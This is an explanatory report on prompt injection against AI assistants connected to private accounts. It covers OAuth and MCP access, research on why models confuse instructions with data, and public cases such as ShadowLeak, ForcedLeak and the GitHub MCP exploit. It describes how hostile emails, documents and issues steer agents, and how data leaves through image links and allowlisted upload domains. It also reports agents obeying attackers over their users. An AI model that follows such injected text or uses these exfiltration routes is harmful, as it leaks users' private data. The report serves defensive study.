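# Prompt injection and data theft in AI assistants connected to private accounts

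## How AI assistants reach private accounts and what prompt injection is

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an instruction its operator or user did not intend. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more of it, and companies have built assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on these models. At first, these assistants mostly processed what users typed. They now also read mail, files, calendars and business records, and in many cases they can send, edit and delete as well.

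Much of the content in private accounts comes from other people. An email may contain an instruction meant for the assistant rather than the mailbox's owner. If the assistant follows it, whoever wrote it can partly use the owner's account without signing in. The harm that has drawn the most attention is data exfiltration, the movement of private data to someone who has no right to it.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's directory listed over 950 outside services that its assistant Claude could connect to, and that millions of people used them every day.

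### One request, from sign-in to reply

To summarise today's mail in a user's Gmail account, an assistant needs a connector, a link that lets it read or act in the user's account with another service. The user has to authorise that link first. Gmail handles this authorisation through OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to another. Without something like it, an outside application has to hold the user's password. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains that the application then gets far more access than it needs, and that the user cannot revoke one application's access without revoking access for all of them.

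Under OAuth, the user signs in with Google, not with the assistant. Google then asks the user to approve the permissions the application wants. If the user agrees, Google sends the application an access token, a string of characters that represents those permissions and expires after a limited time. The application can also obtain a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens, so it can keep its access without asking the user again each time one expires.

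The permissions are coarse. Google offers developers one for viewing messages and settings, another for sending only, a third for reading, composing and sending, and a fourth that adds permanent deletion. It classes the permissions that open the whole mailbox as "restricted", and an application that stores such data on servers must pass a security assessment. None limits reading to certain senders or dates, so an assistant allowed to read a colleague's recent email can also read old bank correspondence and messages from strangers.

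When the user types the request, the application assembles the context, which is everything the model has to work from: standing instructions from whoever built the assistant, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new request. The model cannot open a mailbox. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, it "never runs anything on its own". It writes a tool call, a structured request asking software to do something, in this case to search for mail that arrived today. The connector's software sends that search to Google with the access token attached. Google checks the token and returns the messages. The application then adds their text to the context and calls the model again. Fetching outside text in this way is called retrieval.

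The model may then request a long thread or an attachment, read it, and repeat the process until it writes the summary and the loop ends. A model that works in such a loop, making tool calls and reading their results until a task is done, is an agent, so even summarizing mail is a small agent task. Every round in Anthropic's loop carries the earlier messages forward, so a stranger's email, once retrieved, stays in the context while the model chooses each later step. The software attaches a valid token to whatever tool call the model writes, so the model does not need to see the token, and an attacker who can steer the model does not need to steal it.

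Some tool calls run only after a person approves them. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* states that Claude asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards mail, unless the user has switched on Auto mode or an organisation has allowed those actions without approval. In Auto mode, an automated check looks for risky actions, but Anthropic warns that it can miss some. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes a similar range of settings, from "always ask" to "allow all actions", which is available for some apps. These settings change when ChatGPT asks for approval, but not the access that the user granted at sign-in.

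OpenAI also lets eligible users set up tasks that run whenever a new Gmail message arrives. A stranger can trigger such a task by sending the user an email, though the task pauses if it reaches an action that needs approval.

Copies of private data can remain stored after the assistant has answered a request. Anthropic keeps retrieved mail on its servers with the chat until the user deletes the chat. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* warns that disconnecting an app does not delete the chats, files or memories that already contain its information. It also says that some workplace connections index selected content in advance. A model can therefore have access to private text even in a conversation where it doesn't open the mailbox.

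### The Model Context Protocol

Gmail, Slack and a company's customer database each have their own technical interface, and every assistant used to need separate software for each. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces that separate software with one common format. Anthropic created MCP and released it as an open standard in November 2024, according to IntuitionLabs. The project's documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same plug. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement.

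A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server is a program that offers a service's data and actions as tools. Google runs MCP servers for Gmail, Drive and Calendar, and they inherit the user's permissions. The assistant application, called the host, connects to each server through a separate client. The protocol's design principles say that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. Only the host holds the full conversation and combines what the servers return.

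That separation works between pieces of software but much less well for the text they return, because results from every server end up in the same context, where a sentence retrieved from one service can influence a tool call to another. The Model Context Protocol specification lets the model choose tools and recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The July 2026 version tightened the sign-in rules, for instance by making applications check which sign-in server they are dealing with before they redeem a code. This helps keep credentials from being sent to the wrong place, but it doesn't protect against a hostile email that the assistant retrieves with valid credentials.

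### Who controls what

The user owns the account, chooses what to connect and answers approval prompts. The operator builds or configures the application and decides its standing instructions, its tools and when a person must approve an action. In a workplace, an administrator may make some of these choices for everyone. The provider runs the model and controls its training and any filters on the provider's side. With Claude's or ChatGPT's own apps, the operator and the provider are the same company. A firm that builds a mail assistant on someone else's model is only the operator, and it may send requests through a gateway, a service that forwards them to several providers.

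In the mail example, Google checks the token on each request. A search the user wanted and a search prompted by a hostile email arrive with the same valid token, so this check cannot distinguish between them.

The attacker controls only the wording of a message, where to put it and how often to try again. That is enough to make the message untrusted content, meaning any text or image that someone other than the user or operator could have written. Nearly everything in an ordinary inbox is untrusted by this definition, including mail from friends.

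### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when models were much weaker and few were connected to other systems. On 11 September that year, Riley Goodside published experiments with OpenAI's GPT-3. He asked it to translate a passage into French, and the passage contained an instruction to skip the translation and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after he added a warning that the passage might try to trick it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A Twitter user had used the phrase that May, but Willison's post made it common.

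Willison took the name from SQL injection, an old flaw in software that uses databases. A vulnerable program builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of a command can get it executed. The standard fix is to send the database the command and the visitor's text separately. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but four days after his first post he wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022) that he had no reliable fix. In April 2023 he added to the first post that the separation looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with the model designs of the time.

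Goodside's experiments were direct injection, in which the user types the injected instructions into the system. This tends to harm the operator. That same week, a recruitment start-up released a GPT-3 bot on Twitter, and strangers got it to recite its own instructions and post a threat.

Indirect injection arrives in content the model retrieves, such as an email, document or web page, and its victim is usually the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. They sorted the attacks by how the text reaches the model. An attacker can leave it on a web page for a search to find, send it by email, or trick people into pasting it themselves. The attacker can also put the text in an image, or use a short instruction that makes the model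 fetch a longer one. The paper describes assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send it on as a future possibility. By June 2025, Willison had listed seventeen published cases of data theft by prompt injection in products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and others.

Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two, as Willison (2024) complained. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish them by target. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside a model, typically to get an answer its provider forbids, while prompt injection attacks an application that combines trusted and untrusted text. The distinction matters in the mail example because forwarding a message is a permitted, ordinary action, so training a model to refuse dangerous requests gives it no obvious reason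 to refuse that one. However, Pillar Security notes that two standard reference lists, from the security organisations OWASP and MITRE, classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection, so a product advertised as offering "prompt injection protection" may have been built to address either problem.

Security researchers call a theft zero-click if it needs nothing from the victim beyond normal use of the assistant, and one-click if it needs the victim to click a link once. Many of the flaws behind such attacks have a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies them in a public catalogue. A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker can use it and how much damage can follow. The score does not measure how often anyone has used the flaw.

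### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together allow a prompt injection to steal data from a connected account: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A mail assistant alone can meet all three. For example, an outsider could email an instruction to forward the owner's password-reset messages. When the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, the model reads the instruction, finds the messages and forwards them. Models will act on instructions in retrieved text because they cannot reliably distinguish them from the owner's.

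This theft requires an assistant that can read private data, takes in text from outsiders, and can send data out. If the assistant can open only a mailbox of public press enquiries, the injection may still work, but there is no secret to forward. If it can read only notes that the owner wrote, an outsider has no way to get instructions to the model. If it can read everything but send nothing, it may still find the password-reset message, but it can show it only to the owner.

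The removal has to be complete, which is difficult. The owner's own notes may include a paragraph pasted from a stranger's email. Private data may be in the conversation or the assistant's memory as well as the mailbox. Ways for data to get out are the most numerous. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, load an image or offer a link for the user to click. A second connected app may be another, since OpenAI may pass relevant conversation content to an app when ChatGPT uses it. Even so, Willison considers the way out generally the easiest of the three to remove, and most of the vendors on his 2025 list fixed their products by closing a route out.

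Product development is moving in the other direction. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation described a Gmail connector that could not create, send or modify mail. Android Authority has since reported that Claude can now draft and send replies. The connector therefore now covers all three ingredients, although by default the user must approve a message before Claude sends it.

Some harms don't require all three ingredients. Claude's Google Drive connector can move files to the trash, so a hostile document could try to make Claude trash a folder, and an attacker who only wants the files gone doesn't need a way to send data out. Meta's "Rule of Two", a guideline for agents, tries to cover such cases. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, traces the rule partly to his own trifecta. It permits an agent any two of three ingredients, and the third is the ability to "change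 state or communicate externally", according to the text reposted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). Willison objected in a later addition, which survives in a discussion of *New prompt injection papers*, that an agent with untrusted content and the power to change things can do damage without seeing any private data.

Prompt injection can also make an assistant give false answers. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that injected text could make a search assistant misreport its results or leave out sources, and they expected the same of email summaries. Even a mail assistant that cannot send or delete messages could falsely tell its owner that an invoice is genuine or that nothing today needs a reply. Greshake and colleagues thought the danger was greatest when the reader cannot easily check the original, as with a long document or one in a foreign language. These are also the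 texts people most want summarised.

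## Why models confuse instructions with data

A program can misuse its authority on someone else's behalf even when its code contains no error. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a case from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which turned source code into runnable programs, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

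Hardy concluded that the problem arose because the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify which applied to a given file. He could not blame any single line of its code. He favoured using capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. To direct output to the billing file, the user would have had to supply a capability for it, which he did not have.

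An assistant connected to a mailbox is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it acts with the owner's access token no matter who wrote the words that led to the tool call. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found that agents can mix up two sources of authority even when nobody is attacking. They wrote 100 email threads in which a colleague asked for an internal task that the agent's user had authorised and a message to an outside contact that the user had not approved. GPT-5.2 sent the outside message in 65% of the threads, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user also stated that outside messages needed sign-off, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped sending them, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. The added instruction did much of what Hardy wanted a capability to do, but unlike a capability, it works only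 if the model follows it.

### Why the SQL comparison misleads

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, disputes the idea that prompt injection should have a fix similar to the one for SQL injection. Willison's choice to name one after the other suggests that it should. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, worries in the article that security staff who know the older flaw will expect to eliminate the newer one in the same way.

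Parameterised queries fix SQL injection by leaving gaps in the command and treating the visitor's text only as values for those gaps, so no choice of words can turn it into a command. A language model has no such gaps, because the developer's instructions and the stranger's email reach it as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and it predicts the next token from everything before it. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". He thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and that developers should reduce its likelihood and limit the damage. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

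Providers label text as the operator's instructions, the user's messages or the results of tool calls, and they train models to rank these sources. But the labels are part of the same sequence as the text, and they influence the model's predictions without restricting them. The strength of that influence has to be measured.

### Defining separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a definition. Suppose a model g receives an instruction s and some data d. Take a short extra task x, called the probe, and place it once with the data and once with the instruction. The separation score is the average difference between the two resulting distributions of outputs:

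sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

Here D measures how far apart two distributions are, and E is the average over many combinations of instruction, data and probe. A model scores zero if it produces the same outputs wherever the probe is placed, and high if it carries out the probe only when the probe is part of the instruction.

The paper also defines a version of the score that can be computed, since nobody can list every output a model might produce. Each probe has a one-word answer that would rarely appear otherwise. In one example, the model must judge whether a passage about a product launch is positive or negative, and the passage ends with a probe asking what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the reply, the model has answered the probe. The score considers only the probes that a model answers when they are in the instruction, and it is the share of those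 that the model leaves unanswered when they are in the data.

On 9,160 such items, models from 2023 and 2024 scored between 13.3% and 73.2%. More capable models did not score higher. GPT-4 got 20.8% and GPT-3.5 got 56.6%. A better prompt raised GPT-4's score to 95.3%, although GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped generate the test items. Further training raised the average score of seven smaller models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then carried out only 50.0% of the probes they were supposed to, down from 67.8%. These scores are now out of date, but the definition is still useful. Its limitation is that it averages over harmless probes, whereas an attacker looks for the one wording that works.

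Low separation alone does not prove that the missing boundary causes prompt injection. One way to test this is to change only the boundary, and *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) came close to doing so. An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, whether the token comes from the operator or from a stranger's email. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount, which marks their origin in a way that an attacker cannot forge by changing the text. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on the same ordinary examples, none of which contained attacks.

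Separation rose by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The lack of a reliable mark is therefore part of the reason models confuse instructions with data. The attacks that still worked suggest there are other causes, since a model can receive a correct mark and still follow the marked text.

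### Role confusion

A model that follows an instruction in an email may have mistaken it for the user's, or may have recognized that it came from an email and followed it anyway. Outputs alone cannot distinguish these cases, so *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines what happens inside the models.

The researchers took ordinary web text and wrapped identical passages in five different labels: operator's instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, the model's reply, and tool output. They trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only how the label changed the activations. They then applied it to real user messages relabelled as tool output, the label that a stranger's instructions usually carry when they reach an agent. Across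 four models, the classifier still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool, because the models represented the text mainly according to how it sounded.

This misreading also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues put one fixed request for a private file into web pages, varied the text around it, and measured how closely the model's internal representation of the request resembled that of a user's message before the model wrote anything. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file out 2% of the time in the group with the lowest readings and 70% in the group with the highest. In a separate experiment, they injected text that imitated a model's own reasoning. When another model rewrote that text to remove the style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications succeeded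 almost as often as plausible ones, at 60% and 63%.

The paper concludes from this that models resist injection mostly by recognising attacks they met in training, and do not reliably perceive where text comes from. The evidence that they misperceive the source of text is good, but the claim that role boundaries "dissolve" inside the model goes somewhat too far, because the labels did have an effect. In one model, relabelling lowered the user reading from 99.7% to 87.6%, and the classifier could not have learned anything unless the labels left some trace. The four models were of moderate size, from 20 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Nobody has published the same measurement for the largest models now in use.

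### The Framing Gap

Rahman and Kim reached a similar diagnosis from behaviour alone in *The Framing Gap* (August 2026). Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding an invented secret, which a policy forbade it to send anywhere except one trusted destination. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, never leaked the secret when hostile pages contained an open request for it, but leaked it in 40% of trials overall when the pages presented the same transfer as a routine part of the work. With the most effective of these pages, it leaked the secret every time.

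Rahman and Kim infer that GPT-4o confused instructions with data, taking the injected step for part of its task, rather than that the routine framing overcame its commitment to the policy. To test this, they deleted the policy. Open requests still failed every time, so the policy had not been what stopped them. Leaks under the routine framing rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference well within the variation between identical runs.

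Their other results complicate this reading. A broader policy that forbade passing on the secret in any form cut leaks from 31.9% to zero in 120 trials, so a policy can help a lot if its wording covers the case. Under a version that named particular behaviours but lacked the catch-all, the model leaked the secret 48.8% of the time. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, only to judge whether a page contained an instruction to disclose a secret, it flagged the hostile page in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean ones. The prompt made this easier by telling it what to look for. Still, a weaker model could spot the instruction when that was its only task, so the stronger model cannot have failed because the instruction was undetectable in the text.

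All six models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. The ChatGPT product leaked nothing in 48 trials, but the researchers could not tell which of its components was responsible for this.

### What the proofs establish

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to turn the structural argument into a theorem. They require that a model's decisions, such as whether to call a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. They argue that no mechanism inside a model that processes trusted and untrusted text together can guarantee this.

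Part of the proof concerns guessing where text came from. If trusted and untrusted items are equally common, the best possible guess from the model's internal representations has an error rate of

½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap makes the error greater than zero. But a TV of 0.98 gives an error of 1%, and a TV of 0.999998 gives one in a million. The theorem is equally true of both models, and only one of them would worry the owner of a mailbox.

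The rest of the proof relies on training covering a finite number of ways to encode a message, while an attacker has practically unlimited others. Training therefore cannot guarantee good behaviour on all of them. The proof then concludes that the model fails on some of them, but this does not follow, because a model may behave correctly on cases that nobody has checked. In their discussion, Pant and colleagues claim only that good behaviour cannot be guaranteed, and say that imperfect defences remain worthwhile. Both of the small, older models they tested refused all five of their attacks. The theorem also does not cover systems in which separate software decides which tool calls to allow.

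Abdelnabi, who worked on the 2024 definition of separation, and Bagdasarian now argue that even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not be enough. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the head of department has approved it. The problem is the claim of approval, which the agent needs to take into account if it is true. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compare an honest request with a fraudulent one that looks identical to the agent, so the agent must pay with the same probability q in both cases. The fraud then succeeds with probability q and the honest request fails with probability 1 − q, so lowering one error rate raises the other by the same amount.

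The agent can resolve the ambiguity by checking, for instance by asking the head of department. The theorem does not establish whether such indistinguishable pairs exist in a given deployment, because that depends on what the agent can verify. Some researchers define the problem more narrowly. *SecPO* (2026) assumes that the system has already told the agent which text to trust, and excludes cases where the agent has to work this out or should follow an instruction in the data. This makes it easier to train models to handle the problem, but an assistant that handles refunds by email will still encounter the excluded cases.

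### The arithmetic of persistence

Even a low success rate can matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each injection attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is about 10%. It rises to about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) for a hundred attempts and 95% for three hundred.

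Real injection attempts are not independent, because they share a model, a setting and often a wording. Suppose that one wording in a hundred always works and the other ninety-nine never do. A single attempt with a randomly chosen wording then succeeds 1% of the time. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it a hundred times still has a 1% chance of success, while one who tries all hundred wordings is certain to succeed. A 1% success rate per attempt can therefore mean anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of success after a hundred attempts.

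Measured success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within a hundred. Independent tries at 4.7% would have given 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred. The measured rates were lower, evidently because some attacks kept failing however often the testers repeated them.

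An attacker who learns from failure can do much better than the formula for independent tries predicts. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's fixed emails made a Claude Sonnet 4.6 assistant send an unauthorised message 0.67% of the time. They then had a second instance of the same model write the emails and revise them after each failure, for up to 45 tries per scenario. This succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios, compared with about 26% expected from independent tries at the original rate. Persistence explains only part of that gap, since the attacking model's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases.

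Dependence also changes how the number of victims varies when an attacker targets many people. If an attacker sends one email to a hundred people and each attack has a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims is one. If the outcomes are independent, there will probably be two victims or fewer. If everyone's assistant reacts identically, there is a 99% chance that nobody is harmed and a 1% chance that all hundred are. Repeated attempts also increase the attacker's risk of detection, because failures leave traces. David C therefore recommends logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

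### Structural and rare

A system can have a weakness built into its design that rarely causes harm. Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection to the buffer overflow, an attack that exploits the way computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Computers still do this, but over about three decades engineers contained the attack with many partial defences and safer programming languages. According to David C, SQL injection is also rare on websites now, but that took a decade of breaches, even though developers had an exact fix.

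Training may already be making prompt injection rarer. Willison (2026) wrote in June that providers' efforts appear to make attacks much harder, but warned that 6,000 failed email attempts in one case did not rule out success by a more sophisticated attacker. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate is below about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a million such emails would still produce about 500 successes. A new kind of attack might have a different success rate.

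Models process instructions and data as one sequence of tokens, but this does not determine how often attacks succeed. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases. Instructions and data shared one sequence in both settings, so the difference must come from something else, such as the task, the tools or the training for that setting. The shared sequence also does not determine how many hostile messages a mailbox will receive, or what the assistant could do with the owner's access if one of them worked.

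## The classes of attack shown in public disclosures

Willison had listed seventeen cases of data theft by June 2025, and security researchers have since added more. The cases differ in product and wording, but they can be sorted by how the hostile text got in, what private data the assistant could reach, how the data left, and whether the instruction persisted after the conversation ended.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) uses a more detailed scheme that sorts attacks along nine dimensions, including whether a person could see the hostile text, whether the text takes effect only under some condition, and whether the assistant still completes the user's task. Most of those dimensions describe the injected text. The four questions are about the path the data takes, so they make it easier to see what a fix changed.

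### Typing at a service that holds other people's records

Direct injection threatens private data when the data belongs to someone other than the person typing. This usually happens with customer-service chatbots, because anyone can open the chat window and the company's systems hold all its customers' records.

Fisher (2025) reported in August that researchers at Cybernews had used a single 400-character message to make Lena, Lenovo's support chatbot, expose the session cookies of Lenovo's support staff. A session cookie keeps someone signed in, so a thief who has one can enter the support system without a password, read live chats and possibly search old ones. According to CX Today's *Snapchat AI Spill Shows Why Chatbots Aren’t Ready to Run Customer Support*, the message got the chatbot to run unauthorised scripts on company machines, and Lenovo quickly patched the flaw.

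A similar attack on Eurostar's chatbot achieved much less. Pen Test Partners, a security-testing firm, published its findings on 22 December 2025, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*. The researchers got past the chatbot's filter and could make it reveal its standing instructions. But the researcher quoted in CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* said the injection exposed no other customer's data. Eurostar said that customer data was never at risk, and TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that the company has since dealt with the flaws.

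Apparent leaks of other people's records are harder to judge, because a language model can invent convincing ones. In *URGENT*, independent researcher Uzonyi (2026) told OpenAI that ChatGPT had leaked other users' personal and health data. Bugcrowd, the platform that handles such reports for OpenAI, lists the case as fixed, with its highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward. Uzonyi's own write-up discusses how hard it is to tell a breach from a hallucination. The reward is good evidence that OpenAI found something to repair, but it doesn't establish that the records belonged to real people.

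An operator can protect records against direct injection without improving the model. Suppose a train company's chatbot can look up bookings, and a customer gets it to request someone else's. The model writes the tool call, but the booking system checks the requested booking against the identity of the signed-in customer and rejects the call. Nothing the customer types to the chatbot can change this check, because the booking system doesn't read the conversation.

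This works only if the chatbot passes along the customer's identity. If it connects to the booking system through one powerful account for all customers, it has more authority than the person it is working for, like Hardy's compiler. Lenovo's flaw needed a different fix because an employee's stolen cookie would pass an identity check. The chat software had to stop the chatbot's output from running as code.

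### How hostile text reaches someone else's assistant

Email is the simplest route for indirect injection because anyone who knows an address can write to it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (18 September 2025) describes a zero-click attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads many sources and writes a report. In the demonstration, the attacker sent an email to a user who had connected Gmail. When the user later asked Deep Research to go through the day's mail, the agent read the attacker's email along with the others, took an employee's name and address from a message about personnel matters, and sent them to the attacker's server.

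Attackers can also hide instructions in documents, although the victim usually has to supply the document. In January 2026 Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that can use the files on a person's computer. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which described a user who connected a folder of confidential property files and then uploaded a document from the internet to help analyse them. Hidden instructions in the document caused Claude to send one of the confidential files to the attacker. PromptArmor used the same approach against Rovo, Atlassian's agent for its workplace products, and noted that support tickets, web pages or other connected services could have carried the instructions instead.

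A web page can supply hostile text to an assistant while the user is viewing the page. PromptArmor demonstrated this with Superhuman Go, an assistant that reads the page open in the browser and can also search connected accounts. A user viewing a reviews site asked whether anything in their email would help answer the bad reviews. The site contained an injection, and the assistant leaked financial figures from one of the emails it found.

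Adversa AI reported in August 2026 that hostile web content could make xAI's chatbot Grok leak private data, including chat histories. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) recorded the flaw as unpatched on 20 August, and no fix appears to have been announced since. The OECD entry is a short AI-generated summary, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the basic facts.

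Outsiders can also put text into a private account through calendar invitations. Radware lists these invitations, Teams messages, and records in business software such as HubSpot as routes that should work against Deep Research, but it demonstrated only the Gmail route.

Salesforce customers can publish a web form for sales enquiries, which lets strangers add text directly to the customer database. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes how Noma Security exploited this in an attack it named ForcedLeak. The researchers submitted an enquiry that contained instructions for Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. When an employee asked the agent to process the enquiry, which was a routine task, the agent collected email addresses from the database and sent them to an outside server.

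A tool can carry hostile text in its description or in its results. A malicious or compromised MCP server can put instructions in a tool's description, which the application adds to the model's context before the model calls any tool. Researchers call this tool poisoning. A legitimate tool can also return text written by a stranger. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) demonstrated this with GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file a bug report, called an issue, on a public one. The researchers filed an issue containing an injection and waited for the repository owner's agent to read it.

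Finally, an attacker can get the victim to bring the malicious text into the assistant. In the ChatGPT flaw that Check Point Research published in September 2026, the victim could paste a prompt, open a shared conversation or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT configured by someone else (eSecurity Planet, *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session*, 2026). A pasted prompt is direct injection in form, since the user enters it. But the user is the victim, and the resulting request carries the user's own permissions, so the identity check that protects a booking system would not stop it.

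### What the assistant could reach

The same flaw can be minor in one product and serious in another. PromptArmor found unsafe image loading in both Grammarly's writing agent and Superhuman Go. Grammarly's agent appeared to work only with the open document and the user's questions, so it seldom handled private data and hostile text together. Superhuman Go could read web pages and connect to Gmail, Outlook, the payment service Stripe and other accounts.

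In the GitHub case, the user had given Claude access to both public and private repositories and asked it to look at the open issues on a public one. Claude Opus 4 read the hostile issue, opened the private repositories and copied what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the project) that anyone could view. The published material included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop asks for approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to allow all calls and stop checking them.

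The user had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the agent used the user's account for both, so the attack did not require a fault in GitHub's access controls. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also notes that the demonstration did not directly exploit a flaw in the server.

Authorisation checks outside the model are therefore not a complete defence against indirect attacks. A train company's chatbot can refuse an attacker who types to it directly, because the request comes from the attacker's own account. In an indirect attack, the attacker's text steers the owner's assistant, and the request carries the owner's valid token, as in the earlier mail example, so even a more accurate check would still approve it. The operator can limit the loss by granting the assistant less access, or can add a rule about how data may move. Invariant Labs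 proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session, which would have blocked its own demonstration because the theft needed two.

GitHub tried several other measures. GitHub (2025) announced in August that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, access keys and similar secrets. It warned that this would not stop leaks of other data, so the scan would not have protected the salary in the demonstration. In December, GitHub (2025) began stripping hidden text from issues and comments by default. That helps against concealed instructions, but PromptArmor points out that its own attack on Superhuman would have worked with instructions in plain view.

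GitHub also introduced a lockdown mode, which users have to turn on. In public repositories, it withholds issues and comments by anyone who lacks permission to change the code. This is also a form of authorisation, but it applies to the writer of the text instead of the reader. It would have kept the stranger's issue away from Claude, but it is a considerable drawback for projects that rely on strangers to report bugs. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026) records a flaw in the mode. On a server with several users, it could run its checks for later users with the first user's credentials, which is almost the same problem Hardy originally described.

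### How the data left

Most of these attacks used features meant for other purposes, such as displaying a picture or looking something up. Few relied on the assistant sending an ordinary message, which the owner might have noticed.

**Images and links.** When a reply contains an image, the user's browser fetches it from the web address in the reply. If the model has written private data into that address, the request sends the data to whoever runs the server. The user doesn't have to do anything for this to happen, whereas a link works only if the user clicks it. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites an early case from 2024, in which PromptArmor planted a message in a public Slack channel and Slack's assistant leaked data from private channels through a link.

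Developers have known about this route for years, and many products now load images only from an allowlist of domains. Superhuman's mail application had such a list, but PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that an injection in an unopened email still caused its assistant to leak data. When the user asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant's reply sent out the full contents of several sensitive emails. In another test, a single reply leaked parts of more than 40. Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction*, a second-hand account, reports that Check Point found a way around ChatGPT's stricter Lockdown Mode through previews in the desktop application, and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

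**An allowed domain that accepts uploads.** Superhuman's list of allowed domains did not block the theft because it included a Google domain where anyone can create a form and receive submissions. The data reached the attacker through that domain. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on the first working day after PromptArmor's report and began releasing patches the next day.

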